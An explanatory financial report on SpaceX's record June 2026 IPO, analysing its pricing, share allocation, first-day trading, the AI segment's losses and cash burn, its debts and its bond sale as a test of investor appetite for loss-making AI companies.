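# SpaceX's June 2026 Stock Market Debut as a Test of Whether Investors Will Fund AI Companies

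## What SpaceX sold in June 2026 and on what terms

SpaceX is an American company that launches rockets and sells satellite internet access under the name Starlink. It has also developed artificial intelligence since February 2026. Elon Musk founded the company in 2002 and is its chief executive. On 11 June 2026, SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time, raising $75 billion by selling 555.6 million shares at $135 each. The previous record for a stock market debut was the $29.4 billion raised by the Saudi state oil company Aramco in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026).

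Much of the commentary on the sale was about AI rather than rockets. In February SpaceX had merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models and owns the social network X. The merger meant that SpaceX now had to fund the data centres and chips on which AI developers spend heavily. Its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as these and rockets) far exceeded the cash from its operations, a gap that investors call cash burn. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were also burning cash, and both had filed for their own stock market listings. SpaceX went first, so commentators looked to its sale for a sign of how the public would receive the others.

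The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Musk confirms that SpaceX will go public, after rejecting the idea for years |
| 2 February 2026 | The merger with xAI takes effect |
| 20 May | SpaceX files its prospectus |
| 3 June | SpaceX names a price of $135 a share |
| 4 June | Meetings with investors begin |
| 11 June | SpaceX confirms the price |
| 12 June | The shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange |
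| 15 June | The sale closes, with 15% more shares than the original 555.6 million |

In the February merger, xAI's owners received SpaceX shares and no cash, on terms that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion (Mealha, 2026, *The €3trn question*). Musk controlled both companies, so these valuations did not result from negotiation between independent parties. The June sale was the first time the general public could put a price on the combined company.

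### From prospectus to price

A private company raises money from founders, employees, venture funds and wealthy investors. An initial public offering (IPO) is its first sale of shares to the public, and afterwards the shares trade on an exchange. The company keeps the money from the IPO, but when the new owners later sell their shares on the exchange, the proceeds go to them. A rising share price helps the company only indirectly, by letting it raise cash or buy other businesses with fewer new shares.

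Before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States, it must file a prospectus on Form S-1, which sets out its accounts and risks, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC must then declare the filing effective, which it did for SpaceX on 11 June. ISS Tracker's *SpaceX to raise at least $75 billion in IPO* noted that the 20 May version left out the price and the number of shares. Both appeared on 3 June in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing divides the company into three segments: Space, Connectivity (which is Starlink) and AI. The AI segment includes xAI, the Grok models and the computing power that SpaceX rents to other companies, including Anthropic. The filing lists "expansion of our AI compute infrastructure" as the first use for the new money, ahead of rockets and satellites.

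SpaceX sold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Insiders hold Class B shares with ten votes each, and Musk kept about 82% of all votes, so buyers got a claim on future profits but almost no say in how SpaceX pursues them.

Underwriters are banks that advise on the price of an offering, find buyers and sell the shares for a fee. SpaceX hired 23 of them, led by Goldman Sachs, and paid them $0.90 a share, or $500 million in all, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), a blog post that copies the cover of the final prospectus. That fee is two-thirds of 1% of the $75 billion offering, well below the usual 4% to 7%.

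SpaceX departed furthest from custom on price. Normally a company and its underwriters publish a range, say $20 to $24 a share, and then hold a roadshow, a round of meetings with fund managers, who tell the banks how many shares they would take and at what price. The final price, called the offer price, moves towards the top of the range or above it if orders are heavy, and down if they are thin. Everyone who receives shares in the IPO pays the offer price.

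SpaceX announced an expected price of $135 a share on 3 June instead of a price range, began its roadshow the next day, and sold the shares at that price. Reuters described this as "take-it-or-leave-it" pricing in *Five ways Elon Musk's SpaceX upended Wall Street's IPO playbook* (2026), and found few if any precedents among large American IPOs in *SpaceX sets $135 price for blockbuster IPO, upending Wall Street convention*. SpaceX could have amended its filing to change the terms until 11 June, but it did not. Companies usually set the price after the market closes at 4 p.m., so that sudden news can't upset the sale, but SpaceX announced its price just after 3 p.m.

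In an ordinary IPO, the offer price reflects investor demand because investors' orders influence it. Rick Meckler, a partner at the investment firm Cherry Lane Investments, told The Daily Record in *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026) that he had never seen a company announce a price in place of "the normal process of price discovery based on orders". The $135 price shows what SpaceX asked and that enough buyers accepted, but not how much more they would have paid or at what lower price doubtful investors would have bought shares.

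Some price discovery may have happened in private. Renaissance Capital (2026), an IPO research firm, suggested that the single price and short roadshow might mean SpaceX already had large commitments from investors. If so, the $135 price reflects the opinion of a few big funds as well as Musk's.

Investors asked for more than three times the number of shares on offer, according to Semafor's *SpaceX makes record market debut* (2026). Demand was strong, but it was probably less than three times the $75 billion on offer, because investors who expect to receive only a fraction of their request have good reason to ask for more than they want.

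### Who received the shares, and what SpaceX received

Once the price is final, the underwriters decide how many shares each investor gets, a step called allotment or allocation. Most of an IPO usually goes to institutions such as pension and mutual funds. Mealha says retail investors, meaning individuals who buy for their own accounts, customarily get 5% to 10% of large offerings. SpaceX and its banks set aside as much as 30% for them. The broker Fidelity cut its minimum account balance for would-be buyers from as high as $500,000 to $2,000.

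The process took about a week for small investors. At Fidelity, according to Fortune (2026), customers requested between one and a million shares, confirmed the request on Thursday evening after SpaceX had set the price, and learned on Friday morning whether they would get all, some or none of the shares. Most got a small fraction of what they requested. KSL's *Retail investors build big dreams on small slices of SpaceX* cites Reddit posts from one buyer who reported asking for 1,000 shares and getting 85, and another who reported asking for 555 and getting 10.

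Retail investors worldwide ended up with about 20% of the offering rather than 30%, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026) reported. That is still at least double the customary allocation, and at $135 a share it was worth between $15 billion and $17 billion. Meckler thought such buyers were "probably a little indifferent to the pricing". If that is right, much of the demand reflected enthusiasm for SpaceX more than any calculation of what the company will earn.

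The underwriters also had an over-allotment option, or greenshoe, which gave them 30 days to buy extra shares at the offer price. The banks sell 15% more shares than the company has agreed to issue, so they owe their customers shares they don't yet have, 83.3 million in SpaceX's case. If the market price rises, they use the option to buy the missing shares from the company at $135. If it falls, they buy them on the exchange, which supports the price during the first weeks.

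SpaceX's shares rose, and by Monday 15 June the banks had bought all 83.3 million extra shares. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, said in Saini's *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* that the banks also wanted more stock to fill enormous orders from several big funds.

The option brought SpaceX's proceeds to $85.7 billion. Other reports give $86.2 billion, and the two figures are compatible. The full sale was

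638,888,888 shares × $135 = $86.25 billion,

and the $85.7 billion is what remains after fees and expenses. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) labels the smaller sum "gross", which looks like a slip, since it matches the net figure in the company's own filing of 3 June.

The other number in every headline was the value of the whole company. Market capitalisation is the share price times the number of shares, and for SpaceX at the offer price, before the option, the sum is

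(7.380 billion Class A + 5.696 billion Class B) × $135 = 13.076 billion × $135 ≈ $1.77 trillion.

That is about 40% more than the $1.25 trillion of the February merger, or 35% more excluding the $75 billion of new cash. Some of these shares may never vest. Musk's Class B holding includes 1.3 billion restricted shares, most of which vest only if a million people live in a colony on Mars, among other conditions. Renaissance Capital excluded the restricted shares, included those that employees could claim through options, and valued the company at about $1.7 trillion.

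Investors bought about 5% of SpaceX, and the $1.77 trillion valuation applies the price they paid per share to the whole company, including the 95% that its owners were not selling. SpaceX's free float, the portion of its shares that the public can trade, was unusually small.

### The first day of trading

A newly listed share starts trading later in the day than the rest of the market. The exchange first collects buy and sell orders, and the underwriters hold back the first trade until the orders balance, according to Reuters' *After record IPO, Musk's SpaceX faces next test in market debut* (2026). For SpaceX that took until about 11:45 a.m. on Friday 12 June. The shares opened at $150.00, climbed as high as $176.52 and closed at $160.95, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX jumps 19% in debut, but hurdles lie ahead*. The close was 19% above the $135 offer price but about 9% below the day's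 high, so investors who bought near the high ended the day with a loss. At the close SpaceX was worth about $2.1 trillion. The offer price had valued it at less than $2 trillion.

The 19% gain was good but not extreme by the scale that Matt Kennedy, a strategist at Renaissance Capital, gave The Daily Record the day before. He said that most IPOs rise 10% to 15%, that less than 10% would disappoint and that more than 50% would mean "pure hype". The gain was well short of the 35% jump that derivatives traders had been betting on, according to Semafor.

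SpaceX's 19% first-day rise matches the average of the past several decades, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who keeps the standard records on IPOs (Tully, 2026, *The $17 billion mistake hidden inside SpaceX’s blockbuster IPO*). Ritter also calculates the money "left on the table", which is the extra a company would have raised by charging the closing price. He multiplies the first-day gain per share by the number of shares sold. For SpaceX he gets $14.5 billion, or $16.7 billion with the over-allotment shares. The previous record for an ordinary share offering was $5.9 billion, from the card company Visa in 2008.

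Tully calls this a mistake because a company with SpaceX's AI bills needed the cash. He points out that other sellers have found ways around the problem, such as Google, which set its price by auction in 2004. It would be wrong, though, to conclude that SpaceX could simply have collected another $16.7 billion.

The figure is calculated as if buyers would have taken all 639 million shares at the closing price of $160.95, but they were never offered that many. Far fewer shares sold at that price, in one afternoon of excited trading.

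### What commentators wanted the sale to test

Commentators were using the word "test" before SpaceX had sold any shares. On the day the roadshow began, Paulo Carvão wrote in *Making Sense Of The AI IPO Tsunami Heading For Wall Street* (2026) that private investors had paid for the AI boom and set its prices, and that Wall Street was now preparing to test whether public investors would accept that AI developers could spend hundreds of billions on computing and still grow into trillion-dollar valuations. Nigel Green, who runs deVere Group, a firm that sells financial advice, told InvestData that a blockbuster sale would count as a vote of confidence in AI shares and a disappointing one as a warning about their valuations.

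On the day of the debut, Michigan Public's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026) called it the first of "three big tests of investor appetite for AI-related technology companies", with OpenAI and Anthropic to follow. *IPOs test investor appetite for unprofitable AI giants*, from the market research firm EMARKETER, called it the "first major test" of whether investors will keep funding AI companies that burn billions and are far from profitable.

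Reuters instead described the sale as a test of the "Musk premium", the extra that investors pay for a company because Musk runs it. Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) called it as much a test of Musk as of the appetite for rocketry and AI.

Commentators also disagreed about how soon the result would be clear. Fortune (2026) had an answer by the first evening. It said a big jump above $135 would be a ringing endorsement of Musk's AI plans and a dive would be a rejection, and the shares had jumped. That conclusion was premature, because a one-day rise over a price the seller chose is weak evidence of investor support, especially when the rise is only average. Adam Sarhan, head of the investment firm 50 Park Investments, told The Daily Record that the real test would be how the market absorbed the shares over several weeks.

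Much of this disagreement goes away once one notices that "will investors fund AI companies?" is four questions, and that different evidence answers each.

1. Would investors supply the money? SpaceX had $85.7 billion by 15 June, so in the plainest sense they did. It is less clear that they supplied it for AI, when the same share also buys a piece of Starlink, the rockets and Musk's reputation.
2. At what price? SpaceX chose the $135, and the market price that followed came from a small free float, with index funds (funds that buy whatever is on a published list, in proportions set by the list's rules) about to become buyers. Independent valuations are a better guide here than the first day's trading.
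3. Would they keep the shares? This takes months to answer, partly because of lock-ups, agreements that stop existing shareholders from selling for a set time after an IPO. Until those run out, many of the people who might want to sell can't.
4. Would they do the same for another AI company? SpaceX has a profitable satellite business and a founder with a devoted following among small investors, and an AI developer that lists without either is a harder case. The most direct evidence on this would come from share sales by OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had filed papers with the SEC by the time SpaceX listed.

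## The AI losses investors were asked to fund

Whether buyers of SpaceX shares were funding AI depends partly on where their money would go, and the best evidence on that is the prospectus filed on 20 May. SpaceX had kept its accounts private for 24 years. Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026) noted that the filing gave outsiders their first official look at them.

The accounts combine SpaceX, xAI and X, formerly Twitter, which xAI had bought in March 2025. Because Musk controlled all three companies, the accounts combine them for earlier years too, as if SpaceX had always owned the other two. The 2025 figures therefore include a full year of AI losses from before SpaceX merged with xAI.

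The table uses the figures that SpaceX filed on 3 June, in millions of dollars. Starlink here means the whole Connectivity segment.

| Segment | Revenue, 2025 | Operating result, 2025 | Capital expenditure, 2025 | Revenue, Q1 2026 | Operating result, Q1 2026 | Capital expenditure, Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4,086 | −657 | 3,832 | 619 | −662 | 1,052 |
| Starlink | 11,387 | 4,423 | 4,178 | 3,257 | 1,188 | 1,332 |
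| AI | 3,201 | −6,355 | 12,727 | 818 | −2,469 | 7,723 |
| Whole company | 18,674 | −2,589 | 20,737 | 4,694 | −1,943 | 10,107 |

The AI segment brought in about 17% of SpaceX's revenue in both 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. It took 61% of capital expenditure in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. Without it, SpaceX would have had an operating profit of $3.8 billion in 2025, even after spending $3.0 billion developing Starship, its much larger next rocket.

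The size of the AI loss is easy to check, because the three segments add up to the company total. Taking Starlink's profit and the space loss out of that total leaves

−2,589 − 4,423 + 657 = −6,355,

or a loss of about $6.4 billion, the figure that Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* also reports. A loss of $3.2 billion can't be right, since it would have left the whole company with an operating profit of about $0.6 billion. The segment's revenue was $3.2 billion, which may be where a mistaken figure would come from.

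### Operating loss, net loss and cash burn

SpaceX lost $2.6 billion, $4.9 billion or $14.0 billion in 2025, depending on the measure.

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. It includes capital expenditure only gradually, through a charge called depreciation. If a company pays $30,000 upfront for a chip it expects to use for five years, it counts $6,000 a year as a cost. A company that is building quickly can therefore report an operating loss much smaller than the cash it is spending.

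Net loss also takes in interest, tax, and gains or losses outside the ordinary business. For 2025, in millions, the steps are

−2,589 (operating loss) − 1,945 (interest owed) + 492 (interest earned) − 177 (other items) − 718 (tax) = −4,937.

SpaceX had a tax charge despite losing money, mostly because it reversed a tax benefit recorded in 2024. That year, it had expected to use some research tax credits against future profits, but after its 2025 losses it no longer counted on doing so.

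SpaceX's net loss in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.3 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025. That overstates how fast the business was getting worse, because about $1.9 billion of the loss came from paying off old debts early and a fall in the value of digital assets, rather than from running data centres or rockets.

Cash burn matters most for the question of funding, because it shows how much money a company must find from outside or take from savings. Subtracting the cash from operations from capital expenditure gives, in millions:

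2025: 20,737 − 6,785 = 13,952

First quarter of 2026: 10,107 − 1,047 = 9,060

SpaceX burned about $14 billion in 2025 and then about $9 billion in three months. On the same combined accounts, it burned $5.4 billion in 2024, while in 2023 its cash from operations exceeded capital expenditure by $0.1 billion.

In the first quarter, customers of the space and Starlink businesses paid SpaceX $1.15 billion more in advance than a year earlier. Without that increase, operations would have brought in roughly no cash, and the quarter's cash burn would have been higher. But the capital expenditure figure leaves out at least $1.2 billion in product rebates that SpaceX received, and subtracting them would lower the burn to about $7.9 billion.

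The drop in SpaceX's cash balance is a poor measure of its cash burn. Morningstar pointed out that cash fell by $8.9 billion during the quarter, from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion. This is close to the burn only by coincidence, because SpaceX also raised about $7.1 billion from lenders and investors, after repayments, and moved a similar sum into short-term securities, which it could sell when it needed cash.

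### How much of the burn was AI

SpaceX does not report operating cash by segment, but a rough estimate is possible. For each segment the company gives adjusted EBITDA, which is the operating result before depreciation, pay in the form of shares, and some one-off charges. This is closer to cash than the operating result is, though it leaves out interest, tax and customers' advance payments. Subtracting capital expenditure gives these figures for 2025, in millions:

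| Segment | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital expenditure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 653 | 3,832 | −3,179 |
| Starlink | 7,168 | 4,178 | 2,990 |
| AI | −1,237 | 12,727 | −13,964 |

Starlink's surplus roughly matched the space segment's deficit, and the AI deficit was about as large as the whole company's cash burn. For the first quarter of 2026, the same calculation gives an AI deficit of $8.3 billion and a Starlink surplus of $0.8 billion.

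Starlink's $4.4 billion operating profit offset most of the AI loss in 2025, and in that sense its success is "effectively subsidizing" xAI's spending, as Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* puts it. But Starlink's cash surplus could have covered at most about a fifth of the AI cash deficit, and only if someone else had paid for Starship. Lenders and private investors supplied most of the money, through loans and share purchases that brought in $26.4 billion that year, after repayments.

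At the end of March SpaceX had $23.7 billion in cash and short-term securities, enough to last about eight months at its first-quarter rate of cash burn. SpaceX said it had enough funding for at least a year and could slow its data-centre building or borrow more. But it could not keep building at its first-quarter pace without raising more money.

### What the AI money bought

Most of the AI capital expenditure went into Colossus and Colossus II, data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX measures their capacity by the electrical power the installed chips can draw, which rose from 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 0.8 a year later and 1.0 in March 2026. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

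The company justifies this spending mainly by how fast it can build. It says it brought the first 100,000 chips at Colossus into use in 122 days by fitting out an existing factory, while a new data centre of similar power usually takes about two years. It built its own power generation on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The next stage at Colossus II was to add at least 220,000 more chips.

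The AI segment's operating costs were $9.6 billion in 2025. Research and development, mainly training Grok, accounted for $5.1 billion, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. Of that $3.9 billion increase, $1.7 billion was depreciation on chips, $1.4 billion was cloud computing and other infrastructure, and $0.8 billion was staff and overheads. The segment's total costs rose by $5.4 billion from 2024, while its revenue rose by $0.6 billion.

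Depreciation was bound to increase the losses further. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI segment recorded $1.5 billion in depreciation, including a small amount of similar charges, up from $0.8 billion a year earlier. SpaceX spent another $7.7 billion on AI assets in the 2026 quarter, most of which it had yet to record as an expense. Spread over five years, for example, this spending would add about $1.5 billion a year to costs.

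The name "AI segment" is also misleading, because much of the segment is the social network X. In 2023 and 2024, almost all of the segment's revenue came from advertising, subscriptions and data licensing on X. Its non-advertising revenue grew by $465 million in 2025, and some of that growth came from X, so Grok probably brought in less than half a billion dollars that year unless X's older lines of business shrank. Grok had about 0.9 million paying subscribers at the end of 2025 and 1.9 million three months later.

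X affects the losses too. The 2025 loss includes $487 million in restructuring charges, mostly for settlements with former Twitter employees. In 2023 the segment lost $4.0 billion, but $3.8 billion of that was a write-down, mainly of the Twitter brand after Musk renamed the site. Without restructuring charges and write-downs, the operating loss was close to zero in 2023, $1.3 billion in 2024 and $5.9 billion in 2025. AI spending accounts for nearly all of that rise.

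These accounts stop before May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. At the full rate, one month of that contract would bring in more revenue than the AI segment did in the first quarter.

### The debts of xAI and X

SpaceX had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March 2026, and nearly all of it came from the AI side of the company. SpaceX had borrowed nothing on its own credit line from a group of banks.

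The largest item was a $20 billion bridge loan that SpaceX took out in March. A bridge loan is short-term borrowing that a company plans to replace with longer-term financing. SpaceX used it to pay off two loans owed by X and three debts owed by xAI, including bonds on which xAI paid 12.5% interest. The new loan's interest rate was about 4.6%. The merger therefore had a clear financial benefit for the AI business, but it also exposed SpaceX's shareholders to the debt.

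Another $9.1 billion came from sale and leaseback deals for AI equipment, in which a company sells equipment to an investor and then rents it back. The seller gets cash immediately but owes years of rent. If the seller keeps too much control over the equipment, accountants treat the deal as a loan, and they did so here.

The bridge loan's terms also required SpaceX to put money from the IPO towards repaying it within six months, which could have taken $20 billion, or nearly a quarter of what SpaceX raised. SpaceX (2026) announced a $25 billion bond sale on 23 June and said it would use the proceeds to repay the loan in full, so it no longer needed to use the IPO money.

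### What the proceeds were for

SpaceX said that the IPO money would fund its "growth strategy", but it did not say how much would go to AI computing, rockets or satellites, and it kept wide freedom to change its plans. Investors could not fund Starlink without also funding Grok.

Past spending is a better guide to how SpaceX would use the $85.7 billion. If it divided the money in the same proportions as its first-quarter capital expenditure, about $65 billion would go to AI. At that quarter's rate of cash burn, the $85.7 billion would last a little over two years, but SpaceX expected to spend faster. It told investors that capital expenditure would grow as quickly as it could install power and chips, that the AI segment would take several years to produce steady positive earnings even before depreciation, and that it planned to raise more money by borrowing and selling shares.

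In April SpaceX had also obtained the right to buy Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, for $60 billion in shares. The purchase would use little of the IPO cash but would reduce every other shareholder's stake in SpaceX. If SpaceX chose not to buy Cursor, it would owe the company $10 billion in fees.

SpaceX cited its record to support its request. It had raised just over $9 billion in equity since 2002 to build its rocket and Starlink businesses, and rocket earnings had helped pay for Starlink. Investors had reason to give this achievement weight. But the AI segment's capital expenditure in 2025 alone exceeded that total, and SpaceX faced several well-funded rivals in AI.

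### Data centres in orbit

The growth strategy that the money was to fund includes data centres in space, though the paragraph on the use of proceeds does not mention them. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), data centres on Earth are running short of electricity. In a suitable orbit the sun shines almost all the time, and a solar panel can produce more than five times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground. SpaceX would put AI chips on satellites, power them with solar panels, and send the results to Earth through Starlink. It hoped to launch the first of these satellites as early as 2028.

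SpaceX's long-term goal is to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, a hundred times the capacity it had in March 2026. The company estimates that this would mean carrying about one million tonnes to orbit annually, roughly 450 times the 2,213 tonnes it carried in 2025. The plan depends on Starship, which had made 12 test flights but had not yet begun delivering payloads to orbit. SpaceX acknowledged that large numbers of AI satellites would make economic sense only if Starship became fully reusable, and that the project might never be commercially viable.

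Musk has a personal stake in the plan through about 302 million of his restricted shares, worth $41 billion at the offer price. They vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, a thousand times the 100-gigawatt goal.

When investors bought shares in June 2026, the orbital project was a distant possibility with no revenue, and the spending already under way was in Tennessee and Mississippi.

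### The $28.5 trillion market

To justify spending on this scale, SpaceX told investors that it had identified the "largest actionable total addressable market" in human history, at $28.5 trillion. The estimate leaves out China and Russia. Its parts are:

| Market | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| AI software for businesses | $22.7 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $0.76 trillion |
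| Digital advertising | $0.6 trillion |
| Starlink broadband and mobile | $1.6 trillion |
| Space | $0.37 trillion |

The first four lines make up the AI market, which comes to $26.5 trillion, or 93% of the total. Business software alone is 80%.

A total addressable market is an estimate of how much customers could spend on a type of product, usually per year, if everyone who might buy it did. It covers the sales of every company in the market, so it doesn't predict what one company will sell, and it doesn't measure costs or profit. In 2025, SpaceX's AI segment had revenue equal to about 1/8,000 of its claimed market. Starlink's share of its market was about 1/140.

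For comparison, the US economy produces about $30 trillion a year. Businesses spend far less than $22.7 trillion a year on software, so the estimate seems to assume that AI will do much of the work they now pay people to do. That may happen, but competition could still push prices down until most of the value goes to customers rather than to the companies selling AI.

SpaceX warned readers not to give such estimates undue weight. Projected revenue also depends heavily on the assumed market share. One per cent of the AI market would be $265 billion a year, about 14 times the whole company's 2025 revenue, while 0.01 per cent would be less than the AI segment already earned.

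## The case that the sale proved demand for loss-making AI companies

Investors had three weeks to read about these losses and spending plans before the sale, and they still bought the shares. Many people in finance took this to show that the public would fund loss-making AI companies. In *Market IPO launchpad can accomodate 5 SpaceXes*, a Reuters Breakingviews column of 17 June, Gandel argued that the market could also absorb Anthropic and OpenAI, "with some room left over".

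Gandel compares the offering with the size of the US stock market. In 1993 new companies raised $31 billion, when all US shares were worth about $5 trillion. By the end of 2025 the market had grown to $69 trillion, and Gandel calculates that the same share of it would be $413 billion, more than five times the SpaceX offering. Bankers also said that family offices, wealthy Asian investors and sovereign wealth funds (which invest on behalf of governments) had far more money to invest than expected. The Next Web (2026) added that the listing would free up money for start-ups, because SpaceX's early backers could return tens of billions of dollars to their own investors, who would put much of it into new companies. One of those backers, Valor Equity Partners, held a stake worth almost $70 billion at the offer price.

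This is good evidence that the money exists. Whether its owners will give it to AI companies is a separate matter, and there the argument rests on how investors behaved in June. Put together from what investors, bankers and columnists said at the time, it runs like this:

1. Buyers could see the AI losses in the prospectus.
2. They ordered more than three times as many shares as SpaceX was selling.
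3. They paid a price that they could not bargain over.
4. Other investors bid the shares 19% higher the next day.
5. Eleven days after the debut, professional lenders supplied another $25 billion.

If all this reflects a willingness to fund AI, other developers with large losses should be able to raise money the same way.

### What the buyers knew

The prospectus clearly disclosed the AI losses, and some investors openly looked past them. "This is not a name you're buying based on fundamentals," said Nancy Tengler, who runs Laffer Tengler Investments, in The Straits Times' *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut* (2026). She compared SpaceX to Amazon, which lost money for years after its IPO, and said that a fall to $100 a share would not change her firm's long-term view.

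Others wanted the AI business in particular. Timothy Horan, an analyst at Oppenheimer, argued in Herald Business' *Sovereign wealth funds, asset managers place massive orders* that no other AI company had its own models, data, hardware, factories and capital. Horan expected AI to contribute more to SpaceX's value in the long run than any of its other businesses.

But investors can know about a loss and still wish it weren't there. Anyone who wanted to invest in Starlink had to buy xAI too. In ION Analytics' *Investors rush for shares as SpaceX accelerates IPO timing*, someone involved in preparing the IPO conceded that the pitch was "muddy" because it combined rockets, AI models, computing infrastructure and Twitter. The AI losses did not put buyers off, but that doesn't show that buyers wanted to fund them.

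### How many shares investors really wanted

Underwriters record investors' requests in an order book, and reports of its size grew as the week went on. Reuters put orders above $250 billion on 9 June. The next day Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Is Said to Be More Than Four Times Oversubscribed* (2026) put them at more than four times the shares available. The final total was over $350 billion, including more than $250 billion from institutions, according to Lipschultz, Kniazhevich and Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX’s Record IPO Is Said to Draw Over $350 Billion in Demand*. Individuals ordered more than $100 billion, ICT Business' *SpaceX Raises $75 Billion in IPO* reported. Set against the $75 billion on offer, that makes

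all investors: 350 ÷ 75 ≈ 4.7 times

institutions alone: 250 ÷ 75 ≈ 3.3 times

which may be why some reports said "more than three times" and others "more than four".

Lipschultz and colleagues reported that about 70% of the institutional shares went to sovereign wealth funds and long-only funds, which buy shares but do not bet on falling prices. These investors tend to hold shares for longer than hedge funds do, so their orders are better evidence of lasting support.

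Yet investors pay nothing until the banks fill their orders, so they can easily ask for more shares than they want. If every fund expects to get a quarter of its order, a fund that wants $100 million of shares will ask for $400 million. Orders will then reach four times the offer even if investors want only as many shares as the company is selling. SpaceX's institutional buyers received about a quarter of what they ordered.

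The fixed price also removed one reason for investors to limit their orders, because heavy demand was unlikely to push the price above $135. The main risk of ordering too many shares was receiving more than a fund wanted. A placement agent, who arranges private share sales, described choosing an order size to ION Analytics as "a delicate balance", because a fund that asked for too little might get nothing.

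No outsider knows how much investors inflated their orders, but real demand would have covered the $75 billion sale as long as the average investor asked for no more than about 4.7 times what they wanted. If the average investor asked for twice what they wanted, real demand was $175 billion. ION Analytics' *SpaceX may soar on listing but gravity could yet bring valuation down* notes that some investors in popular IPOs have ordered ten times what they wanted. If everyone had done so here, real demand would have been $35 billion, less than half the offer.

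Inflation that extreme was probably not widespread. If it had been, investors would have received far more shares than they wanted and rushed to sell them, and the price would probably have fallen. The price rose, and the underwriters found buyers for another 83.3 million shares, although purchases by index funds could have hidden some early selling. Investors probably wanted more than $75 billion of shares at $135, but how much more can't be determined from the order book.

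Investors' reasons for wanting SpaceX shares are also less clear than the totals suggest. One banker told ION Analytics that professional investors would conclude "I have to be in it, because what if it works?" Fund managers look bad if a very large company's shares soar and their rivals own them but they don't, so they may buy even if they think the price is too high. SpaceX shares had also been hard to get before the IPO. Wang's *How Musk's tactics left investors clamoring for SpaceX stock and ignoring risks* describes an investor who bought $10 million of stock in 2018 through a connection with one of Musk's cousins. Some of the June demand began years earlier, before SpaceX owned an AI company.

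A market strategist interviewed by ION Analytics cited Facebook's 2012 IPO as a warning, because its huge order book concealed weak demand. Facebook's shares lost about half their value within months but later recovered and rose many times over, so the example is a warning about order books more than about the companies selling shares.

### The price, and the next day's rise

Investors could not bargain over the $135 price during the roadshow, but some had already influenced it. In late May, after consulting investors, SpaceX lowered its target valuation from above $2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s $75 billion IPO is well oversubscribed as order books close*. Some investors who heard the early pitch "couldn't make the math work", ION Analytics reported.

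This makes the third premise false for the large funds SpaceX consulted, though it still holds for small investors. It doesn't weaken the overall case much, because a price that came down after large investors objected is better evidence of what they would pay than a number Musk chose alone. The lower price also suggests that demand had a limit, since SpaceX evidently doubted it could sell this many shares at a valuation above $2 trillion.

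The 19% rise on the first day is weaker evidence, because SpaceX received none of the money from trading on the exchange and a small free float can exaggerate a rise. If that rise counts in favour of the case, then the shares' first trades below $135, on 15 July, count against it.

### The bond sale

On 23 June SpaceX borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering*, published by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks, calls it the largest first sale of investment-grade bonds by any company. "Investment grade" means that rating agencies consider the borrower fairly unlikely to default.

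| Repayment due | Amount | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7 billion | 5.35% |
| 2033 | $6 billion | 5.65% |
| 2036 | $6 billion | 5.875% |
| 2046 | $2.5 billion | 6.60% |
| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 6.65% |

The interest comes to about $1.46 billion a year, a third of Starlink's operating profit in 2025.

The bond sale was in some ways a stricter test than the IPO. SpaceX sold the bonds under rules that limit US sales to large institutions, so small investors who admire Musk could not add to demand. Orders also affected the price. During the sale, the banks cut the extra interest on the ten-year bonds, compared with US government debt, by about a quarter of a percentage point to 1.4 points, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026).

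Orders of nearly $90 billion also let SpaceX raise $25 billion, up from the $20 billion it first sought, Quartz (2026) reported. A Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) had already given a range of $20 billion to $25 billion, so the increase was not a complete surprise. Orders fell from that peak to $73 billion by the time the banks set the final terms, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). That was 2.9 times the amount on sale, below that year's average of about four times for investment-grade bonds.

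Lenders were also more concerned than shareholders with whether SpaceX could keep paying its debts until 2031 or 2056. A shareholder's gains have no limit if AI makes SpaceX much more valuable, but a lender receives only the agreed interest and the original sum, however well the company does. "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't," Grant Nachman of Shorecliff Asset Management told Treasury & Risk. Lenders therefore have reason to study cash burn and debt closely, but little reason to care whether Grok beats its rivals.

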